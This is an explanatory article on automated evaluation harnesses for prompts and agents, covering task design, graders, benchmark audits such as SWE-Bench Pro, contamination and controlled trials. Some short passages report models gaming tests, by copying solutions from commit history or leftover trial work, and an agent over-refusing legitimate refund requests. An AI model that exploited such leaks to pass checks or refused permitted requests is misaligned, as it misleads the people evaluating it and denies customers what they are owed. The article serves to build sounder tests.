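# Automated evaluation harnesses for prompts and agents: test suites, scoring and version comparison

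## What an evaluation harness is and how its parts fit together

An evaluation harness is software that runs an AI system on a set of test tasks, records what happens, scores the results and adds up the scores. Teams that build products on large language models use harnesses for much the same reason that other programmers use automated tests, which is to catch anything a change has broken before customers do. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, and many of its tasks have no single correct answer (a polite, accurate reply to an angry customer can take many forms). A harness therefore mostly measures how often the system succeeds, rather than giving the single pass or fail of a conventional test.

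*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses published on GitHub, distinguishes the harness from the benchmark. The benchmark supplies the tasks, reference answers and scoring rules, and the harness carries out the measurement. Faults in either can distort a score, but harness faults are harder to notice because they may show up as a small shift in an average, without a crash or error message.

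### Prompts, agents and scaffolds

The simplest thing to test is a prompt, the written instructions that a developer sends to a language model along with the user's input. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the prompt tells the model to sort IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other" and to reply with only one of those words. A person has already labeled the test tickets (a dead monitor is "Hardware"), and the scoring code checks whether the model's answer equals the label. Each ticket requires one model call and one string comparison, and the score is the share of matches.

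An agent puts a model in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as looking up an order, and a program executes it and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop continues until the model finishes or hits a limit. The program is necessary because, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, a bare model takes text in and puts text out, keeps no memory between calls, and can only express an intent to use a tool. This program, called the scaffold, also assembles the instructions and tool descriptions, keeps track of earlier steps and decides when to stop.

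*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the runtime code around it. H has six parts: what the model can observe, how the code manages the model's context, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and verification. According to the paper, a better prompt can clarify the task or specify the answer's format, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks or keep up with changes that occur while the agent works.

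"We changed the agent" can mean several things, so a test result is only useful if we know which configuration produced it. A *version* is one complete configuration of prompt, model, tools, scaffold and settings. Rewording one sentence of the prompt makes a new version, and so does running the old prompt on a newer model.

Even an unchanged version doesn't behave the same way every time. A language model writes text in small pieces. For each piece, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software then usually draws one at random using those probabilities. This may never matter in a one-word classification, but in an agent, a different word at the second step can lead to a different database query at the third, and every later step builds on the result. Anthropic's engineering article *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps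 90% on one and 50% on another, so an agent may fail a task today that it passed yesterday, even though nothing has changed.

### One task, from starting state to score

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent can look up orders, read the refund policy, check a customer's identity and issue a refund. Version A, which now answers customers, sometimes refunds purchases that the policy excludes, so the team has rewritten the prompt to create version B. The team compares the two versions using a *suite*, a fixed collection of tasks that the harness runs as a whole. This suite has 200 tasks.

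A *task* is one test case with a defined input, a starting state and criteria for success. In simplified notation, one of the 200 might look like this:

```
task: refund-017
customer: "My kettle arrived cracked. I want my money back. Order 4471."
starting state:
  order 4471:      kettle, $48, delivered 6 days ago
  refund policy:   damaged goods, up to 30 days after delivery
  refunds issued:  none
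graders:
  1. database:     exactly one refund, of $48, on order 4471
  2. tool calls:   identity check succeeded before the refund
  3. LLM judge:    reply states the amount and when it will arrive
pass if: all three graders pass
```

The harness first builds the starting state, a fresh copy of the shop's database in which order 4471 exists and nobody has refunded it. Then it sends the customer's message to version A. In tests of conversational agents, a second language model often plays the customer and answers any questions the agent asks. The agent looks up the order, reads the policy, checks the customer's identity, issues the refund and writes a reply. A *trial* is a single attempt like this, by one version at one task.

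A trial's *transcript* is its full record, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. Its *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end, here the contents of the database. The two can contradict each other. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent tells the customer the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. The refund agent could likewise promise $48 without ever calling the refund tool. Checking the outcome would catch both errors. But the harness needs the transcript to detect an agent that refunded the kettle without finding out who was asking, because the database would show the same $48 refund as after a proper check.

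A *grader* is whatever scores a trial: code, a language model or a person. The first two graders above are code. The third is an *LLM judge*, a language model that checks whether the reply meets the stated criterion. String matching would be awkward here because a reply can word the refund information in many ways. If version A issues the right refund but doesn't say when it will arrive, graders 1 and 2 pass, grader 3 fails, and the trial fails under the all-or-nothing rule. A team could instead weight the graders and set a passing threshold. The choice affects the results because the all-or-nothing rule counts a missing date and a refund to the wrong person as the same failure.

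The harness does this for the other 199 tasks, each from its own clean starting state, and adds up the passes. Suppose A passes 150 of the 200, a suite score of 75%. Version B then attempts the same tasks from the same starting states, with the same graders, and passes 160, or 80%. A useful harness also reports which tasks the two versions differ on. Here B passes 22 tasks that A failed and fails 12 that A passed, a net gain of 10 tasks, or 5 percentage points.

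### The evaluation harness and the scaffold

Much of the literature on agents also uses "harness" for the scaffold. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness", which it also calls a "scaffold". Guo and colleagues use the term "execution harness". Hugging Face published its glossary after one of its authors asked people at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, about the terms and got differing explanations. Hugging Face concedes that many of the terms have no universally accepted definition. Its glossary draws a finer distinction, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model.

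For testing, the important distinction is between the code being measured and the code that measures it. The scaffold is part of the product, and the agent can't run without it. In the refund example, it includes the code that passes the model's request to the payment system. The evaluation harness includes the code that resets the database and counts the passes, which the shop could delete without customers noticing.

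Both can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found graders that rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the fixes.

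### Where the tools came from

Regression testing, which is older than language models, is the practice of re-running existing tests after every change to a program to make sure that whatever worked before still works. Test suites tend to grow with each defect that someone finds, so programmers automated the job.

The first widely used harness for language models had a different purpose, which was to compare models with one another. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, released the first version of its LM Evaluation Harness in September 2021 under the title *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation*. EleutherAI explains in *Evaluating LLMs* that it built the harness because minor details of implementation often determine a model's score, and papers often left out the code that would have revealed them. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation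 of Language Models*, the harness's developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), gave several models the same multiple-choice science questions in two common prompt formats. Switching from one format to the other raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. A lab that compared its own model's score with one copied from a rival's paper could easily have been measuring a difference in prompt format. The harness gives every model the same inputs through the same code and lets users decide which benchmarks matter. The May 2026 release, *lm-eval 0.4.12*, covers more than 60 academic benchmarks and can test models on the user's own machines or through commercial services.

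OpenAI's Evals brought evaluation harnesses closer to product teams. OpenAI published the code in 2023 alongside GPT-4, as Analytics India Magazine's *After Whisper, OpenAI Quietly Launches Evals* reported, together with a public registry of tests. OpenAI describes the framework as a way to evaluate a model or a system built on one, which includes a company's own prompt or application. OpenAI later added a hosted version to its platform, but has since made it read-only and plans to shut it down on November 30, 2026. It has pointed users to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that developers can run on their own machines. Switching is easier than it might be because, according to OpenAI, both tools combine test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria.

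Evaluating agents also requires an environment for them to act in. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released the open-source framework *Inspect* in 2024. Inspect builds an evaluation from a dataset, a "solver" and a "scorer". The solver can be a single model call or a complete scaffold, and sandboxes isolate any code the model writes. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, also built Harbor. According to Harbor's *Motivation*, users had surprised the team by using the benchmark for other purposes, such as building their own tests and tuning prompts, and running such tasks in bulk had proved hard. In Harbor's *Core Concepts*, a task consists of an instruction, a test script and a container, which is an isolated, disposable computing environment. Harbor runs many trials in parallel, and users also train and optimize agents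 with it. Terminal-Bench now runs in Harbor, with a command in which users specify the suite, agent and model separately.

Tools differ more in vocabulary than in structure. For example, "Task" has a different meaning in Inspect than in some other tools. In Inspect, it is the whole evaluation, including the dataset, solver and scorer.

| Part | Anthropic | Inspect | Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test case | task | sample | task |
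| The collection of test cases | evaluation suite | dataset | dataset |
| What scores the result | grader | scorer | test script |
| The code around the model | agent harness, scaffold | solver | agent |
| The record of an attempt | transcript, trace, trajectory | log | trajectory |

Tools built for agents are still a minority. Zhao and colleagues found that 94.7% of the 57 harnesses they studied could run a batch of inputs through a model, while 31.6% could run an interactive loop of many turns. They sampled only public projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, which leaves out tools that companies built for internal use.

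### Three questions for a score

The shop's team needs to use its two numbers, 75% and 80%, to determine whether the agent succeeded, whether B is better than A, and whether to release B.

A grader can be wrong about whether the agent succeeded, because the criteria someone wrote for it can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the evaluation counted this as a failure. A grader can also pass an agent that should have failed, and people are less likely to report that mistake.

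Even if the graders are accurate, some or all of B's 10-task lead could be luck, because version A might pass 146 tasks, or 153, if it were run again. Zhao and colleagues found that 96.5% of the harnesses they studied computed averages or similar totals, but only 22.8% could attach any measure of uncertainty to a score, and 8.8% could alert a team when a score had dropped between runs.

The release decision also depends on details that the total score omits. The team may well accept the 12 new failures if they are replies with a missing date, but a 5-point gain elsewhere won't make up for it if B has started to refund strangers. Biderman and colleagues write that conclusions about a model's behavior should be "*informed by*, not *constituted by*" its scores, so somebody has to read the refund agent's transcripts for those 12 tasks.

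## Choosing, checking and maintaining the test tasks

A suite score measures performance only on the chosen tasks. If none of the shop's 200 tasks involves a customer who lies about a delivery date, a score of 75% or 80% is not evidence of how the agent handles such a customer. A faulty task can do more harm than a missing one, because it adds a wrong verdict to the total and nobody notices until they read the transcript.

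### Where tasks come from

Anthropic advises teams to begin with the checks they already run by hand, such as the few conversations a developer tries before each release. These take little work to convert into test tasks, but they only cover what the developers thought of. Once a product has users, teams can draw more tasks from the bug tracker and support queue. For example, if a customer complains that the agent refused a refund for a parcel that never arrived, the team can write a task with the same order and a refund as the right answer. Complaints are sparse, though, and skew toward severe problems. They also rarely reveal refunds granted by mistake, since the customers who receive them have no reason to complain.

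Production transcripts contain those silent errors, along with the odd phrasings and half-finished requests that developers don't invent. They don't include correct answers, so somebody has to decide what the agent should have done in each. They are often unavailable for privacy reasons, according to *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company SAP. They also don't cover policies that haven't taken effect yet.

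Experts can write tasks for cases that the records lack. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes customer-service cases with hand-written deciding facts, tool results and correct outcomes. The simulated customer's opening message states a goal and an identity but leaves out the deciding facts, so the agent has to find them. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, a model generates most scenarios, but the ones with adversarial customers are hand-written, each around a specific boundary in the policy. Expert work is slow and expensive, and experts may write more clearly than customers do.

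Generating tasks with a model is far cheaper. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) paid $2.31 to generate two suites of 90 scenarios each, one for an airline's support agent and one for a retailer's. A typical template, from *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), requires a user goal, a starting state, hidden facts about the user, expected tool calls and success criteria, and forbids real customer data. But a generator can overlook rules even in a document it has just processed. Yadav's generator extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy, but none of the resulting scenarios traced back to the policy's 24-hour cancellation rule.

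Generators also tend to write easy cases without specific guidance. To counter this, EDGEGEN extracts the five most important rules from the agent's policy, lists combinations of them that a customer might ask the agent to break, and searches the database for records that make each request concrete. In one resulting task, a customer asks to exchange a water bottle for a hoodie, which the policy forbids. Abichandani and colleagues mainly used these tasks to improve agents, and measured the improvement on only 10 to 15 human-written tasks per benchmark, so their results are indirect evidence that the generated tasks make good tests.

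*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to extract checkable rules from a single prompt, such as "return only the part of speech tag", and write test inputs for each. It also reverses every rule and writes inputs designed to provoke a violation. On 22 prompts and four models, its tests produced more rule-breaking outputs than those of a carefully instructed baseline generator, and the reversed rules were the most productive. About 89% of the extracted rules were in the prompts; the model made up the rest, partly to fill gaps in the instructions. The method covers only single-turn prompts and checks only whether outputs follow the rules, so a model that labels a noun as a verb passes if it returns only the label.

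### Starting with 20 to 50 tasks

Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start, and that teams delay building a suite because they think they need hundreds. It reasons that changes to an agent early in its development tend to have large effects, which a small sample can show. If a new prompt raised the refund agent from 9 passes to 21 on a 30-task suite, that gain of 40 percentage points would be unlikely to be luck. But the 5-point difference between versions A and B would amount to only one or two tasks out of 30, and A's score might change by that much if it were run again. Anthropic therefore expects mature agents to need larger and harder suites. A later section covers the statistics of how much larger.

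Drawing tasks from recorded failures makes any new version of an agent look like an improvement, even if nothing has changed. If an agent succeeds half the time on some task, the team may collect that task on a day when it failed, and the same agent will then pass it half the time. Running the old version on the finished suite as well corrects for this. A score on such a suite also doesn't estimate how often the agent fails customers, because the team picked the tasks for being troublesome.

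### Making a refund task

Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. Task refund-017, about a cracked kettle, should meet this standard because the kettle arrived 6 days ago and the policy allows 30. If the policy said only "reported promptly", two support managers might well disagree, and their disagreement would add noise to the scores.

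The agent must also have a way to learn every requirement the graders check. Refund-017 requires the reply to say when the money will arrive. If the agent's instructions don't mention this, an agent that follows them perfectly can fail. In an example Anthropic gives from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place.

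Next the team writes a *reference solution*, a known correct answer that should pass every grader. For refund-017 it's a short script that looks up order 4471, reads the policy, runs the identity check, refunds $48 and sends a suitable reply. The harness runs the script in place of the agent. If the database grader rejects it, perhaps because the refund tool records 4,800 cents and the grader expects 48 dollars, the team has found a bug it might otherwise have blamed on a model. The team also checks any task that a current frontier model fails in all of 100 trials, because Anthropic says the cause is most often a broken task.

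A reference solution shows that correct work can pass, but wrong work might pass too. In ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, every generated test has to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy, as Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes. The equivalent for the shop is an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. It's a particularly useful check on tasks where the right answer is no:

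```
task: refund-018
customer: "My kettle arrived cracked. I want my money back. Order 4472."
starting state:
  order 4472:      kettle, $48, delivered 41 days ago
  refund policy:   damaged goods, up to 30 days after delivery
  refunds issued:  none
graders:
  1. database:     no refund on order 4472
  2. tool calls:   agent looked up the order and read the policy
  3. LLM judge:    reply declines and gives the 30-day limit as the reason
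pass if: all three graders pass
```

This task differs from refund-017 only in its order number and delivery date, so an agent that reliably passes both is probably using the date. Grader 1 would be nearly worthless alone, because an agent that never replied would leave the database in the right state. The same flaw affected τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It got credit for the impossible requests, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket.

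Yadav found the same weakness in the successor, τ²-bench, after changing an agent so that it always transferred the customer to a human. On the generated scenarios, scores based on checks of the final database fell by 7 points for the airline and did not fall for the retailer, while scores from an LLM judge that read the transcripts fell by 22 and 20 points.

Generated refusal tasks also need a check, included in EDGEGEN, that the database supports the reason for refusing. If a generator writes a story about a 41-day-old kettle but records its age as 14 days, refusing becomes wrong and the task penalizes agents that correctly accept the request. EVA-Bench's pipeline avoids such mismatches by generating the customer's goal, the starting database and the expected final state together.

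### Testing in both directions

Anthropic learned the value of paired tasks while deciding when its Claude.ai assistant should search the web. An assistant that searches for nearly everything would score well on a suite containing only questions that need a search. The team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model can answer from what it knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

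The refund team could easily build a one-sided suite. Version A is known to refund purchases the policy excludes, so a suite drawn from its failures would consist mostly of requests that should be refused. A version that refused everybody would then score close to 100%. Excessive refusal is a realistic fault. When Yadav deleted the cancellation rule from the airline agent's policy, expecting the agent to do worse, it did better on the 13 hand-written tasks involving the rule, because it had been applying the rule too broadly and refusing legitimate requests.

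### Capability suites, regression suites and saturation

A *capability suite* measures improvement on tasks that the agent often fails. A *regression suite* contains tasks that the agent already passes, so its score should stay near 100%, and a drop means that something has broken. If the two scores are averaged, gains in one suite can hide losses in the other. The shop's 5-point gain combined 22 new passes with 12 new failures. If version A had been passing those 12 tasks reliably, a separate regression score would have made the loss obvious.

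Tasks can move from one suite to the other. Refunding an order paid for partly with a gift card might begin as a capability task that version A passes one time in five. Once a later version passes it reliably over repeated trials, the team moves it into the regression suite and runs it after every change. Anthropic calls this "graduating". It also recommends writing capability tasks for features that don't work yet, so that running the suite on a new model shows which features now work.

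A capability suite *saturates* when the agent passes every solvable task in it. Near that point, large improvements produce small changes in the score, because only the hardest tasks are left. Anthropic's example is Qodo, a code-review startup that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests had the model write code in a single attempt, but the model's gains were on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo built a new agent-based evaluation, which Anthropic says gave a much clearer picture of progress. Anthropic sells the model and includes no scores in its account, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them, because a test made of short tasks can't measure improvement on long ones.

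A score that stops rising can also have another cause, which is that the remaining tasks are broken.

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, gives a model a bug report or feature request from a real software project and grades the resulting code with tests from that project. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 were still faulty.

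After SWE-bench Verified scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI examined the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of 138 audited tasks had serious faults. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above the earlier estimate. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

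An independent reviewer objected the next day in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer because it was copied from a project before the project's developers fixed the bug.

OpenAI's own audit followed in July 2026. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, it covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 then ran in parallel:

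- AI agents inspected each task's code and ran its tests, several times over. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment, which was that 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were broken.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they consulted the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

OpenAI put the overall share at about 30%. It sorted the faults into four kinds, all of which could easily occur in the refund suite:

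| Fault | In SWE-Bench Pro | In a refund suite | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests demand an implementation detail that the task doesn't specify | The grader accepts only the exact phrase "within 5 business days" | Good work fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The task omits a requirement that the tests enforce and a reader couldn't infer | The judge expects a reference number that no instruction mentions | Good work fails |
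| Low-coverage tests | Tests check only part of the requested feature | The grader checks that a refund exists but not its amount | Bad work passes |
| Misleading prompt | The task contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behavior | The policy says 30 days and the grader refuses after 14 | Good work fails |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space, but whose hidden test expected two.

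The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers found them in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review found them in 4.1%. Such tests are easy to miss because they let incorrect solutions pass, and people tend to investigate failures. Both reviews looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

The faults didn't only lower scores. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks, so even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. The tests may have been lax, or the model may have guessed or remembered requirements that the tasks never stated.

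OpenAI retracted its recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro after five months and named no replacement. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI also didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate anyone's score on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that covers what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, and what the maintainers did about leaks. Ganhotra would hold companies' internal suites to the same standard.

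### Contamination

A task is *contaminated* when the model has already seen it or its solution, usually in training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its tasks and solutions come from public code. In its February study, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced the parameter.

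The test environment can also contain the answer. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because, The Decoder reports, some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes.

Private tasks are much less exposed to contamination. OpenAI now favors tasks that experts write privately, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. For benchmarks that must be public, it suggests password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers that let AI developers find the files and filter them out of training data. The refund team's tasks have never been on the internet, but an engineer could still contaminate them by pasting refund-017 and its correct answer into version B's prompt as an example. A later section covers the slower process of fitting a prompt to its test suite.

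### How much of the agent's behavior a suite covers

A large test suite can still cover a narrow range of tasks. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% come from five of the benchmark's twelve projects. About 90% of the tasks are fixes that an experienced engineer could finish within an hour.

Programmers have long measured *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests execute. The same measure applies to a scaffold, which is ordinary code. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured coverage of the code that processes the model's output in ten widely used open-source agents. The developers' own tests executed 44% of those lines on average, with a range from 5% to 93%.

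Line coverage can't show whether anyone has tested the 30-day refund limit, because that rule is a sentence in a policy document. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes that agent testing has no widely accepted standard of adequacy and that teams rely on their own judgment. Researchers have proposed several measures:

- *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) estimates how well tests cover the requirements in a prompt, using the model's attention mechanism (the part that weighs the words of the input). The tests in question check code that a model generated from the prompt, so it's unclear how well the measure would carry over to a support agent.
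- *AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage, including the share of supported models tested. It uses a geometric mean, so a zero on any of the five makes the total zero.
- Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, list every tool that each agent in a system may use, every tool it may not use and every handoff between agents, and then count how many the tests exercise.

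Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a prohibition as tested only if a test tempts the agent to break it and produces explicit evidence of what happened. The absence of a forbidden call isn't enough. In ten small systems, all running the same inexpensive model, they tried to provoke violations of 248 prohibitions and succeeded with 23. The refund agent has an equivalent rule that it must check identity before it pays. Two hundred cooperative customers would leave that rule untested, so the suite needs some who try to talk the agent out of the check.

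Yadav tested how thin coverage affects defect detection by planting seven defects in the airline agent, one at a time. A suite counted as catching a defect if its pass rate fell by more than 10 points and the fall was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 90 generated scenarios caught one defect and the 50 hand-written tasks caught none. Much of this is because a defect can lower the score only through the tasks that it affects and that currently pass. If a suite of N tasks has b such tasks, the score can fall by at most b/N. Suppose 8 of the shop's 200 tasks involve the 30-day limit and version A passes 6 of them. A new version that never applied the limit would lose at most 3 points through those tasks, and improvements elsewhere could easily offset that loss.

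That happened when Yadav removed the agent's tool for canceling reservations. The agent failed all three hand-written tasks that needed the tool and that it had passed before, yet its total rose from 25 of 50 to 27 because of chance changes on other tasks. The experiment was small, with one run per scenario, and two of those three original passes didn't recur in reruns with the tool in place. The b/N limit doesn't depend on those runs, and a team can calculate it before changing anything. Yadav recommends reporting results by requirement as well as in total. Varied scenarios also seem to help. A set of 30 scenarios with only straightforward requests caught none of the seven defects, while mixed sets of the same size occasionally caught one, usually the forced transfers to a human.

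### Upkeep

If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, Refund-017 still has the right answer, since the kettle arrived 6 days ago, but a task with a toaster that arrived 20 days ago now rewards the agent for breaking the policy. Outdated tasks are easier to repair if each task records which rule it tests. PromptPex links its tests to rules, so a team could delete the tests for an abandoned rule and generate new ones for its replacement.

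*CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in production, which goes further by generating a new suite from the latest text whenever the policy changes. The paper warns that a large number of cases doesn't guarantee good coverage of the policy's branches. The system then freezes the suite so that every candidate version in that period faces the same tasks. Scores on the old and new suites aren't comparable, so if version A scored 75% before the change to 14 days, the shop has to run A again on the revised tasks before comparing it with B.

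Someone also has to be responsible for this work. After trying several arrangements, Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to maintain the shared infrastructure while domain experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks and run the evaluations themselves. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to write tasks, using an AI coding tool for the programming. At the shop, someone in customer support is probably best placed to notice that the toaster task is out of date.

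## Running the agent under controlled conditions

To compare version A with version B, the shop's team needs the rewritten prompt to be the only difference between the two runs. If B also ran on a newer model, or at an hour when the order database was slow, that difference could explain its 5-point lead. Some of these differences are hard to see afterwards, so the team has to write down what it ran.

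### What to record

A record for version A might look like this:

```
version: A
prompt:     refund-agent.txt, revision 41
model:      exact dated release, not "latest"
sampling:   temperature 0.7, reasoning effort medium
tools:      order lookup, policy reader, identity check, refund
            (names, descriptions and parameters, revision 12)
scaffold:   code revision 318, up to 2 retries per tool call
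limits:     20 model calls, 120 seconds, 30,000 tokens
```

The tool descriptions belong in the record because they are part of the model's input, and rewording one can change when the agent uses the tool. The limits matter because an agent that needs 22 model calls to finish a task will fail under a limit of 20.

Temperature controls how strongly the model's output favors likely text. The model gives each candidate piece of text i a score zᵢ, and the software picks it with probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. If one candidate scores 1 higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. Because temperature changes these probabilities, the same prompt run at two temperatures counts as two versions.

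The team also needs a record of the run itself. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend logging the time along with the model's identifier, since a hosted model can change while keeping the same name. The record should also include the suite's revision, the machine's memory limit and the configuration of any LLM judge. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, the software vendor Arize's account of a talk by the Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, warns that a new judge model can change the score of an agent that hasn't changed.

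### When the provider changes the model

Most teams call a provider's model by name over the internet. Some names are aliases, which point to whichever release the provider currently prefers. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments, using five OpenAI models. Two of the models were the March and June 2023 releases behind the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo", so developers who used the alias moved from one to the other without changing their code. Between those releases, the simplest prompt's accuracy on 1,000 online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while the accuracy of a prompt with two worked examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%, making it the better of the two.

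If the shop had tested version A before such an update and version B after it, the 5-point difference would combine the effects of the new prompt and the new model. The team would have to run both prompts on the same release to isolate the prompt's effect. It couldn't just subtract a standard correction for the update, because the update helps some prompts and hurts others.

Providers now typically offer pinned releases, which are supposed to stay the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only large jumps. They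 found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which any company can download and host. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services.

No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new serving software. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other possible causes, including further training, a compressed copy of the model and a revised system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues showed that services change without notice, but they didn't measure whether the changes affected scores on real tasks.

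Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. Early complaints from users were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. According to Chishti and colleagues, routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A team that ran its test suite during those weeks could have recorded the correct model name and still measured a faulty service.

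Other reports of silent changes are weaker. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function written by Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail one the next, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so this may have been chance. They also cite a 2023 finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months, and say this happened "without any version change". Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study compared two explicitly different versions.

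The simplest protection is to pin the release and run A and B side by side, alternating between them task by task, so that a change in the middle of the run affects both about equally. Running A again for every comparison, instead of reusing its old 75%, doubles the cost. Hourly monitoring like Chauvin and colleagues' is much cheaper, at about 14 cents a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices. But it requires a service that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

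### An isolated trial, step by step

Each trial should start from the same state and leave nothing behind for the next one. For refund-017, the task with the cracked kettle, the harness does the following:

1. It loads a fresh copy of the shop's database and sets the date. If the task's author simply typed in March 1 as the delivery date, the kettle would be 6 days old on March 7 but 41 days old on April 11, and the task would then reward a refund that the policy forbids.
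2. It starts a clean container with the scaffold and tools. The container holds test credentials that can't reach the real payment system.
3. It sends the customer's message and runs the agent.
4. It saves the transcript, including the exact text that the scaffold sent to the model at each step, along with logs from the tools and the database.
5. It inspects the outcome in the database.
6. It deletes the container and the database copy.

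If the harness reused one copy of the database, the next trial after a successful run of refund-017 would begin with the kettle already refunded. The database grader requires exactly one refund, so it would pass an agent that did nothing and fail one that correctly issued the refund.

Leftover data can also raise an agent's score without making it any better at the tasks. Anthropic found that in some internal evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the project's commit history, which still contained work from earlier trials. Shared resources can lower scores instead. If ten trials share a machine that runs out of memory, all ten may fail together, and one fault will look like ten separate failures.

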